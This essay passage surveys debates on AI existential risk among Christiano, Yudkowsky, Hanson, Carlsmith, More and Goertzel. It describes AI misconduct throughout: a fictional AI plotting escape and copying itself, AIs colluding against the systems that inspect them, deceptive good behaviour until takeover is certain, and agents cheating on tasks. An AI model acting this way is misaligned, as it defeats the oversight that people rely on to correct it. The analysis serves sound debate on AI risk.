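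Christiano expects AI to become useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. An AI can suggest ideas, find faults in them and propose repairs long before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks an AI that could double that pace could also greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs might fail at alignment just as humans have. He is arguing against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself while alignment research continues at human speed.

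This works only if AI helps both kinds of research to a similar degree, and it may not. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, and can train an AI to find such methods. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a future superintelligence will be safe.

Humans would also have to judge what the AI proposes. Yudkowsky thinks they couldn't. Christiano thinks this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, a mathematician can spend ten years finding a proof that another can check in a month.

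Yudkowsky also worries that an AI able to do such advanced research could talk its human judges into anything. Christiano answers that developers would train it mainly for research, with tools and many other AIs to help it, so it may well become superhuman at research before persuasion. Yudkowsky's other worry is that AIs could secretly bargain with each other, as in his story of the AI that wants staples and the inspector that wants paperclips. Christiano says a sensible scheme would not depend on what the inspector wants. Developers would keep selecting for systems that raise convincing objections to other systems' work, much as they would select for skill at a competitive game.

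The general rule about checking is sound, but engineers usually check a design partly by using it and seeing whether it fails. An alignment plan might pass every inspection and fail only when the AI is too strong to correct. Christiano knows this. He says his organisation has studied problems such as harmful actions whose effects no human could recognise for many years, and AIs that learn to reproduce their judges' mistakes. His argument is a good reason to expect useful help from AI, but it doesn't show how much of that help anyone could safely trust.

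### Why he rejects pivotal acts

Christiano thinks the search for a pivotal act, such as destroying every rival's chips, leads to unrealistic stories and bad advice for AI companies. He thinks aligned AIs could instead lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow, and that no single one of these would have to be decisive.

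His political objection is stronger. A company able to destroy the world's chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over secretly and how fiercely states would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival. Yudkowsky has since moved closer to Christiano on this point, because the treaty he now supports relies on governments.

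### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Reviewers who take the danger seriously raised related objections to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts his P(doom) below 25% and guesses that MIRI's is around 95–99%. He recommends the book to ordinary readers. He also rejects the usual excuses for ignoring the subject, because he struggles to put the chance of the worst-case scenario within a decade below 5–10%.

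Alexander's main complaint is about the story in the middle of the book. A company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips at once for sixteen hours, using a new technique that makes it far smarter the more chips it has. Sable plots its escape and copies itself onto outside computers. Later it spreads an infection that seems mild but causes cancer, and people give Sable more and more computing power to find cures. The new technique looks to Alexander like an invention that conveniently supplies the sudden change moderates don't expect. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should argue for it, since this is where they disagree with everyone else.

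In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier makes a similar complaint about the whole argument. She too worries about superintelligence. But she argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, and that the book offers little argument that it won't. She is also suspicious of how little the conclusion has changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and expected it to end up with alien values. The book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that companies now grow AI by training.

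Collier thinks modern training might even be evidence against his view, since developers train these systems on human writing. Chatbots that flatter their users or, in one famous case, act like a jealous lover are behaving badly but hardly in an alien way, and developers had made open hostility very rare. That was more comforting in September 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, though an agent that cheats to finish its task is not very alien either.

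Yudkowsky told Collier that his case does not depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book at more length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Past spaceflight is relevant to deflecting it, but there is still only one chance. Harms says work on today's AI is likewise relevant but insufficient. People would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they still wouldn't have experience with an AI that could succeed.

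In the discussion under Harms's post, Collier admitted that she had overstated the role of a runaway intelligence explosion. She still thought the story needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and those before it. She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could conquer the world. Biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could design the necessary organisms without many slow laboratory experiments. AIs might therefore outperform human experts for a long period without being able to defeat humanity, and what people did in that period would matter a great deal. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

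Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the critical attempt, because some system will be the first that could win. But if progress comes in small steps, that system will closely resemble its predecessor, which people will have already studied. Anyone nearly certain of disaster needs a reason to think this resemblance won't help. Yudkowsky's reason is that an AI has a motive to behave while it knows it would lose, and the first AI that could win no longer has that motive. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if ability grew smoothly. Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will behave much like its predecessors. That uncertainty is a good reason for fear, but it does not justify the confidence of the book's title.

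### A ban or many smaller measures

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), objected mainly to the proposed ban. In his review, he called the ban extremely unlikely to happen. He wrote that it might even do harm if stopping the leaders let others catch up and the race later resumed with more competitors. He also thought it distracted from practical measures people could take now. Readers discuss the paragraph containing these objections in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

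Bensinger read this as more or less a call for governments to sit back, which MacAskill denied. MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the definition, and considers estimates of up to about 40% for AI takeover part of the same broad outlook. He wants society to have the option of slowing AI down, welcomes government monitoring of computing power, and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach in which many technical and political measures each help a little.

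MacAskill worries that talk of a ban drives away support. He had recently tried to persuade someone who could have doubled the philanthropic money going to AI safety. The potential donor took the risk seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they thought was stupid. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely responsible for this impression. This is a single anecdote, and an alarming message may have won over other donors he never met.

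Bensinger accepted that he had misjudged MacAskill's views, but complained that readers of the review would not guess how much the two sides agreed. Both thought the situation was crazy and that a slowdown might be needed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sided with MacAskill. He said the book centred on a much stronger claim than these, so a reviewer could reasonably respond to that one. In his own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience and suggested skipping the third, which contains the proposals.

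One reader asked MacAskill how small measures could add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill answered a similar challenge by asking how anyone could be so sure that they wouldn't. If each measure lowers the risk a little, his approach clearly makes sense. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk stays close to certainty until somebody solves the whole problem. Even if they are right, a small step has some value when nobody knows how much work is enough, because it might complete the solution. Only someone confident that the solution is very far away can treat such steps as nearly worthless.

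The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends Yudkowsky and Soares without sharing their confidence. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he says people who believe only a ban would work should ask for a ban, and people who believe in smaller measures should ask for those. Alexander finds the treaty reasonable given Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions, and doesn't doubt that major countries could enforce a ban once they agreed on one. He wanted to read more about how to get them to agree.

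### What Yudkowsky's past predictions show

People who can't settle these arguments for themselves may defer to whoever has thought about them longest, which usually means Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, advised against giving his estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject. Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, collected several predictions that he thought were dramatic and overconfident:

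- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he pictured a few programmers in a basement reaching superintelligence through new insights, with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

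Christiano adds that Yudkowsky wrongly expected physicists not to find the Higgs boson.

Garfinkel admits that he picked bad predictions on purpose and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was around twenty when he made the first two, and has long disowned his writing from that period. He also described the 2001 forecast as a guess that depended on funding. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He added that the people around effective altruism had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually original without having unusually reliable probabilities.

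Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction of extinction failed because the technology did not arrive. That is better evidence about his forecasting than survival alone, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. It is fair to conclude that he has tended to expect dramatic technology too soon and too confidently, and to discount a 99% estimate from him for that reason. But his record isn't enough to decide whether to replace it with 50% or 5%, and it has no bearing on whether training can give an AI good goals. Garfinkel's 2022 estimate, a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century, has to rest on other arguments.

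Much of Yudkowsky's case rests on intuitions that he finds hard to explain but believes the last twenty years have confirmed. Christiano says that if the intuitions have been confirmed, they should produce better forecasts than other people's, and he offered to compete with him on any forecasting questions Yudkowsky thought would show this.

The exact probability matters when deciding what to fund. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, that work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, the work matters in only one future out of ten thousand, and a donor should probably put the money elsewhere.

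### Iteration or theory first

On the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and argue, Christiano and Yudkowsky have come to represent two ways of working. Researchers who trust iteration usually expect gradual progress. They reproduce a problem in an existing system, try a fix, see what breaks and try again on the next, stronger system. Work that assumes future AI will resemble today's is often called "prosaic alignment", and most safety researchers at AI companies do something like it.

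Other researchers want a theory first. Nobody can fully explain why large neural networks behave as they do on examples unlike their training data, so a remedy that works on one system may fail unexpectedly on the next. They value experiments but think people need a theory to know how far the results extend. They also point out that surprises usually make things worse. If a rocket's designers have overlooked something, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected.

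Companies are not waiting for a theory, as MIRI found, so researchers who want a theory first have a reason to want AI development to slow down. Researchers who trust iteration need new systems to experiment on, although existing ones could keep them busy for a long time.

Neither man fits his side very well. Much of Christiano's research is theoretical. His organisation's best-known problem is how to make an AI report what it knows when it could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people rely on. He studies cases where almost everything goes wrong, though much of his hope comes from the possibility that the real world will be easier. Yudkowsky denies that he is waiting for a clever theory. He doesn't think people can solve alignment on paper or by adjusting weak systems. He would leave the choice of method to the more intelligent researchers he wants humanity to produce during a halt.

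## Hanson: AI will arrive through ordinary competition, and AIs are our descendants

Robin Hanson doubts there will be a critical attempt of the kind Yudkowsky and Christiano both fear. He expects many companies to sell many AIs, under much the same laws and market pressures as other products, until AIs do most of the world's work and own much of its wealth. He regards those AIs as humanity's descendants. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the university's page *Robin D. Hanson*.

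### Many AIs, watched by their makers

In April 2023, after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, Hanson published *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in the magazine Quillette. He argues that most innovation has come in small steps, even during the Industrial Revolution, and that most change has been lawful and peaceful for at least a century. So he thinks the most likely future is "lawful capitalism", in which the best AI in each field has many rivals of similar ability. To leave everyone else behind, one project would need an advance that was unusually large, broad and secret, and Hanson thinks advances with even one of these traits are rare.

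In this future, makers and customers roughly choose an AI's values. An AI that cheats its users costs its maker money, so the maker monitors it in ordinary use and tests it in strange situations. Some AIs will still go wrong. Hanson compares the worst failures to a manager stealing from a firm's owners, or to a military coup. Such failures harm the organisation or country concerned but don't usually threaten the rest of the world.

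Readers of the LessWrong linkpost to Hanson's essay disagreed about whether anyone "roughly chooses" an AI's values. One thought current technology was far from allowing it. Another replied that OpenAI had clearly shaped GPT-4, which behaved far better than it had before being trained on human ratings. Both could be right, since the second reader was describing behaviour and the first was worried about the goals behind it. Hanson accepts some uncertainty about goals as long as someone can catch and punish bad behaviour.

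The 2026 incidents at OpenAI are a fair test of Hanson's claim that makers watch their AIs closely. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the dispute that followed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen there over three months. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this language dangerously misleading, but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed much better testing and containment. Even on Seth's account, then, a leading company with strong reasons to monitor its AIs had not monitored them well enough. Still, the damage looked closer to burglary than to extinction, which is roughly what Hanson would predict.

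Hanson also used to argue that most work on AI risk should wait. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared early work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that people solve problems better once they have concrete designs. They now have concrete designs and failures, so his own reasoning supports doing much more of the work today.

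### Who gains as AI grows valuable

Hanson divides the world into AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. If all three groups save at the same rate and lose the same share of their wealth to theft, the AIs and the owners grow richer relative to everyone else as AIs become more capable. Almost everyone alive today belongs to the third group, because their main asset is their ability to earn a wage.

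That asset could lose its value because AIs are easy to copy. Whenever an AI worker earns much more than it costs to run, people have a reason to make more copies, until pay falls close to the running cost. Humans competing for the same jobs would have to accept similar pay, which might not feed them. Without enough charity, most humans might starve. Hanson doesn't think a sudden change of this sort is the most likely outcome, but he thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

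People who own assets would do well, even if their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. If the human share fell to a hundredth of its current size while total wealth grew a thousandfold, humans would be ten times as rich. Hanson thinks the share could well shrink, since AIs may be more patient and productive than people, or better protected from theft.

AIs might also collect what economists call agency rents, which are gains that someone acting on an owner's behalf can keep because the owner can't fully see what they do. The manager of a distant mine might pad the payroll with relatives, and the owner might find it cheaper to offer a bonus for good results than to check every name. Hanson expects the owners of AIs to need similar incentives. Over time humans might live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. Many critics find that unacceptable, even if the AIs earned their position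 under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge.

### Why AIs might respect property

Hanson accepts that AIs could revolt. In a mild revolt, they would take only their own freedom. In what he calls a "grabby" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would take everything else too, and most humans might be killed or starve. He points out that humans could already do this to each other, since working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings.

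Hanson says economists give legal punishment and social disapproval most of the credit for stopping people from robbing others, though many people would credit morality. People who start a grabby revolution, in which a majority robs a minority, also have to fear the next one, since a new majority might form and rob some of the winners. He thinks the same fears would restrain AIs, especially because companies will design them to think roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs.

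A commenter under Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), a detailed reply to Hanson, adds that AIs may not see themselves as one side. The commenter argues that clever people could probably defeat everyone else but have never tried, because they have little in common apart from being clever. An AI planning a revolt would also have to tell other AIs, and any of them might report it. Another reader objected that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Agents at OpenAI cooperated to cheat on a task, which suggests that AIs don't need to see themselves as a group to work together against instructions, though cheating on a task is very different from a revolt.

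### When the overseers are outmatched

Christiano described a future in which humans gradually lose control to AIs. Hanson took this to mean that agency problems get worse when the agent is very clever, and replied that economic research doesn't support this. Hanson said in the AI Impacts interview that Christiano then told him he was worried about the redistribution of wealth, not an agency problem. This baffled Hanson, and the exchange didn't settle whether cleverer agents make agency problems worse.

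Human institutions give some support to Hanson's view. Patients rely on surgeons whose work they can't judge, and shareholders rely on managers who know far more than they do, mostly without disaster. But patients and shareholders can usually get help from someone as able as the expert, such as a second surgeon or an auditor. If every AI were far more intelligent than humans, people would have to hire AIs to check other AIs, and trust that the checkers weren't colluding with the AIs they checked.

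The research is also less reassuring than Hanson suggests. In standard economic models of agency, the owner and the agent are both perfectly rational, and the owner's only disadvantage is a lack of information. These models are a poor guide to an owner who couldn't understand the information even if the agent shared it.

The comparison with retirees has a similar weakness. Workers have a personal interest in the safety of retirees because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but no AI will ever become a human. A less comfortable comparison is with European settlers in America and Australia, who enforced strict property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. This did little to endanger the settlers' own titles because everyone could see who was a settler. If AIs could distinguish humans from AIs just as clearly, the fear of being robbed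 next would restrain them much less. Humans would be safer if their property depended on the same courts and contracts that AIs used with each other, because AIs couldn't then easily abolish human property rights without damaging the system they relied on themselves.

### Making AI companies pay for accidents

Hanson would extend liability law to cover AI failures that might hurt outsiders more than the company responsible. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposes rules for an AI that rapidly becomes powerful. The law usually makes people pay for an accident only if they were careless. It makes them pay regardless for unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite or pet tigers, where nobody knows how much care is enough, and Hanson would treat AI the same way. He would add extra damages for warning signs such as an AI stealing from outsiders or fighting its owners for control of itself.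 He would also require companies to carry insurance, because the harm might exceed what they own.

Nobody can sue after human extinction, but Hanson answers that for every extreme disaster there are probably many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. He thinks heavy damages for those would give companies a reason to prevent the worst case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has a related plan to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, and he compares it with Hanson's in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Yudkowsky said he could see Hanson's rules helping if governments enforced them worldwide.

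An essay in Noema argues for strict liability but points out that an AI that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Trout (2024) doubts that extra damages would make companies more careful, since they might find it safer to spend the money on lawyers. Trout also notes that governments have historically insured risks that private insurers can't, such as terrorism. The LessWrong post *Foom Liability*, a response to Hanson, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. Its author at first took Hanson's idea for a near-total ban on AGI, and later came to prefer it to any likely pause.

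Compulsory insurance would at least give someone other than the AI company a financial reason to inspect its work. Whether it could prevent extinction depends on how often there are near misses. If AIs often try to take control and fail, insurers will learn what to charge for. But if Yudkowsky is right that a capable AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, insurers might see years of good behaviour and lower their prices.

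### Insurance against losing every job

Hanson calls his other insurance scheme the most obviously helpful policy response to advanced AI, and says he has never persuaded any of his worried friends to pursue it. He explains it in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias. First, someone precisely defines the event to insure against. In his example, the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a fixed date. Then someone takes a broad investment, such as a global index fund, and splits each share into two certificates. One becomes a full share if the event happens by the date, and the other does if it doesn't.

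Exactly one of the two certificates will pay out, so together they should cost the same as an ordinary share. If a share costs $100 and investors think the event has about a 5% chance of happening, the first certificate would cost roughly $5 and the second $95. Workers would buy the first kind, which they could sell to live on if the robots arrive. Investors would buy the second kind to get a full share at a discount if the robots don't arrive. The prices would also provide a public estimate of the danger. Hanson prefers this to a basic income paid from local taxes, because the AI economy might develop elsewhere and leave the local government with little to tax.

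He estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But $300 is the fair price for a single payment of $30,000, and these workers might never earn again. A worker would need $600,000 to draw $30,000 every year at a 5% return, and insuring that sum would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. The insurance would cost less if investment returns rose sharply after the event, which is quite possible in an AI boom. A slower decline in work, over fifteen years for example, might never trigger a payment.

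Zvi Mowshowitz complained that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment wrecked society. Hanson replied that insuring more people would reduce that damage. He also thinks regulations may currently stop anyone from selling such certificates to workers, and that getting those rules changed might be most of the task.

### Free AIs and emulated people

Hanson advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. If competition keeps AI pay close to running costs, an owner who frees an AI loses very little, and the AI might work better as a free agent. A slave revolt could kill many people and damage relations with AIs for a long time. He thinks the main danger is that frightened humans will refuse to free AIs and so turn them into enemies. Yudkowsky would object that an AI with the wrong goals has reasons to take over no matter how well people treat it.

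Hanson also thinks that brain emulations, or "ems", could make the future more human. His book *The Age of Em*, which he discusses on The Jim Rutt Show, describes a world where people upload human minds and the copies soon become the basis of the whole economy. Hanson thinks ems could remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks long after both exist. In that case, minds copied from humans would hold much of the power in an automated economy.

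This would reassure only those who, like Hanson, count ems as human, and it wouldn't help anyone who lives on wages. An employer can copy an em as easily as any other software, so ems would push down pay in the same way. Powerful AI has also arrived before anyone has emulated a human brain, and ems can't soften the transition if it ends before they exist.

### The charge of "othering"

Hanson thinks the best single explanation for disagreement about AI risk is that some people "other" AIs more, meaning that they single AIs out for suspicion or control because AIs seem different. He says human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mainly through competition and accident, and will keep changing with or without AI. He therefore asks people to judge a future with AI against a future without it. Humans in the distant future might horrify us as much as we would horrify the ancient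 Greeks, so he sees no good reason to fear artificial descendants so much more than biological ones.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson challenges people who fear AIs much more than they fear human descendants. He says they must believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture started to change much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that. Faster change is relevant because he thinks an AI economy might grow so quickly that people would live through changes that would otherwise take thousands of years.

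Hanson calls AIs our "mind children", Moravec's phrase, and expects them to inherit humour, love, stories, markets and law from us. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked how Hanson knew they would inherit any of this, and whether he would withdraw his support if they didn't. Another asked whether superintelligent llamas would count as our descendants if humans had engineered them. Hanson had also written that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. A reader replied that an animal that adopted infants at random would not spread its own genes by doing so. That objection seems right, and it means Hanson's case depends on cultural inheritance, which is a better basis for it.

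### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge seriously but thinks it misses much of what people are afraid of. He points out that Yudkowsky and his allies are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that AIs are made of silicon. Some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you aren't prejudiced for wanting to keep him from power.

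Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people or take their property from the fear that AIs will fill the future with things of no value. Hanson tends to treat the two together. On the first fear, Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that companies will train AIs to fit into the economy to claiming that AIs will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that law will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power.

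Carlsmith finds the second fear more interesting because he thinks Hanson may be partly right that human values would drift a long way without AI. But if they drifted so far that our descendants made a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to influence human values too. The comparison is therefore no reason to worry less about AI.

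Hanson can reply that we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith says this proves little, since nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and beings who loved suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood everything we know. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed, so he can't easily argue that the Greeks would have come to approve of ours. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and thinks people who work on alignment should too. He adds that current AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing than choosing which people will be born does.

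The disagreement about whether AIs will kill us depends mostly on whether law can bind AIs that are stronger than the people it protects. If it can, humans could be safe among AIs with quite alien values; otherwise, fear of AIs is reasonable even if the people who feel it are prejudiced. The disagreement about the long-term future depends more on whether AIs will inherit enough of what humans care about, and on that question Hanson's comparison with future humans is much more persuasive.

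Hanson made this argument again in a September 2026 post called *Don't Other AIs*, but his other recent posts are mostly about morality and "cultural drift". He worries that modern societies keep changing their values without any feedback to show which changes are harmful, and that civilisations may go on rising and falling as a result. So he does want people to steer how human values change. He seems to judge a culture by whether it can adapt and survive, and a civilisation of AIs might pass that test even if it kept nothing that humans care about.

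## Transhumanists who want AGI built

Hanson expects AGI to come whether or not anyone wants it, but Max More, Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil and Natasha Vita-More want it built, mainly because they think it could cure ageing and let people become much more than they are now. They don't claim that AGI is safe, and Goertzel has said it could wipe out humanity. But they think that outcome is too unlikely to justify a halt, and that a halt would itself cause deaths.

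### The proactionary principle

Max More drew up the proactionary principle after a 2004 Extropy Institute summit. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. Under one popular version of that principle, governments should act against a possible harm before science has established its cause, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. More objected in *The Proactionary Principle* that people who reason this way imagine the worst case for a new technology and assume that doing without it does no harm. He thinks they would have stopped chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

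That version had seven clauses. A later one, which More (2005), also in *The Proactionary Principle*, posted to the Extropians' list for comment, has ten. None of them mentions AI, but they apply to it fairly directly:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Whoever wants a restriction must prove the case for it, so Yudkowsky would have to show that AGI is dangerous, and its builders would not have to show that it is safe.
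2. Use objective methods. Decision-makers should publish how they made their forecasts, appoint a devil's advocate and choose disinterested experts. Such experts are hard to find in AI, where many work for the companies or campaign against them.
3. Be comprehensive. Decision-makers should compare all the reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count what people lose by giving a technology up. Supporters of a pause would have to count the cures it delayed.
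4. Be open. Everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say. For AGI that means everyone alive.
5. Simplify. Methods should be no more complex than the problem requires.
6. Set priorities. Threats to "human and other intelligent life" (a phrase that might cover AIs) come before threats to other species. Immediate threats come before distant ones, proven before hypothetical, and irreversible before passing.
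7. Keep measures proportionate. Restrictions make sense only against harms that are both severe and reasonably probable, and harms that people could adapt to count for less.
8. Respect trade-offs. People should make their own choices about risk wherever they can. This suits an experimental drug better than AGI, because nobody can opt out of extinction.
9. Treat risks symmetrically. A death from ageing matters as much as a death from a machine.
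10. Revisit decisions. Any halt to AI would need a fixed point at which governments looked at it again.

Under clause 6, extinction by AI belongs near the bottom of More's order because the threat is hypothetical, but near the top because it is completely irreversible. More wants decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which depends on the size and likelihood of a harm. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any proven danger. Clause 7 also gives little support to people who want AGI built, because humanity can't adapt after it is extinct. Someone who accepted all ten clauses and shared Christiano's estimates could reasonably favour strict limits on AI, unless AGI would also save an enormous number of lives.

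Max More values freedom to innovate partly because people learn by acting. This is a good argument about chlorine, where people can survive a mistake and correct it, but a weak reply to Yudkowsky, whose main claim is that people won't survive a mistake with AGI.

### Liability instead of a regulator

Max More applied the principle to AI in his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood accused him of seeing only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. More replied in the comments that he wanted to hold the makers and users of AI accountable through liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposes a central department of AI because he thinks such agencies have bad incentives and often come to serve the industries they regulate. His example of harmful regulation is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His position is close to Hanson's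 and has the same difficulty, that nobody can sue after an extinction.

Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, also attacked how the essay estimated the danger. More had quoted a list of eight conditions that must all hold for an AI catastrophe. The AI must be truly intelligent, agentic (able to pursue aims by itself), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If each condition has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives about 0.4%. Wood answered that AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways, so people should add up the chances of each.

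More conceded that he had felt uneasy about multiplying, and that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles was mostly suitable for assessing the scenario in which AI kills everyone. But even there, multiplying is misleading if people treat the conditions as independent, because an AI that is highly intelligent and agentic is also more likely to be deceptive and hard to control. With a 90% chance for each condition, the product rises from 0.4% to 43%. Uniqueness may not be a necessary condition, since Yudkowsky expects rival AIs to make deals with each other.

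### A surge, not a singularity

More's confidence also rests on his doubts about a sudden singularity. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he didn't expect a superintelligence to follow immediately. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to make themselves much smarter. An AI that thought like a human, only faster, might do no better. Even a real superintelligence, he argued, would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and companies.

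Four years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More guessed that the surge would arrive around the middle of this century. He also worried that people would treat the singularity as a "Future Rapture" that other people's work would bring about. He had already met advocates of life extension who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time.

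More is still sceptical. According to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he has become more cautious about the near future and doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing. He commented under one of his 2025 essays that there was no sign yet of AI speeding up economic growth. In January 2026 he said that language models had done nothing truly novel. That claim was out of date within the year, because AI systems went on to prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

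These doubts weaken his own argument for moving quickly. If today's AI won't soon cure ageing, pausing it would lead to fewer deaths than he suggests. A surge would give people more time to notice problems, but, as Harms argued against Collier, some system would still be the first that could defeat humanity.

### Who would enforce a ban

More's political objection is stronger. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of a debate with Yudkowsky, More said that preventing AI development everywhere would take so much top-down control that it would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He could cite MIRI's draft treaty, which would require chip clusters to be registered and forbid some research.

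Governments already control nuclear weapons material without becoming a world dictatorship. But Anders Sandberg pointed out in the same debate that a nuclear weapon requires a massive enrichment plant, whereas AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient. A ban would therefore need more intrusive inspections every year. People might tolerate that for five years, but Yudkowsky and Soares probably need the ban to last several decades.

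### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010, many readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented on Goertzel's blog that they hoped his OpenCog project would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He replied in an essay on the IEET website, attacking the "Scary Idea", a warning about any advanced AGI without a provably safe design. He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and couldn't find the argument set out, so he reconstructed it from four premises.

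| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them | Doubtful: human values have always changed and take many forms, and they seem fairly robust |
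| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be fairly gradual |
| A hard takeoff without a provably safe design would very probably produce an AGI that ignores humans' right to exist | Unknown: it depends on features of the AGI that people will discover by experiment |

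The answer about human values is the least convincing. Values have varied widely between cultures, but everyone in those cultures had a human brain, so the survival of values in humans is weak evidence about whether they would survive in a machine.

Goertzel had a stronger case when he argued that provable safety was probably impossible. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists might revise, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into an exact mathematical goal. He also thought any intelligent system running on realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. MIRI's later failure suggests he was right about the difficulty, though Yudkowsky took it as a reason not to build AGI at all.

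Goertzel wanted people to build early AGIs (such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers), study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause or do something else. He joked that avoiding AGI for speculative reasons amounted to killing his grandmother, because AGI might have cured her. Companies have since given researchers plenty of early systems to study, but nobody has organised the collective decision.

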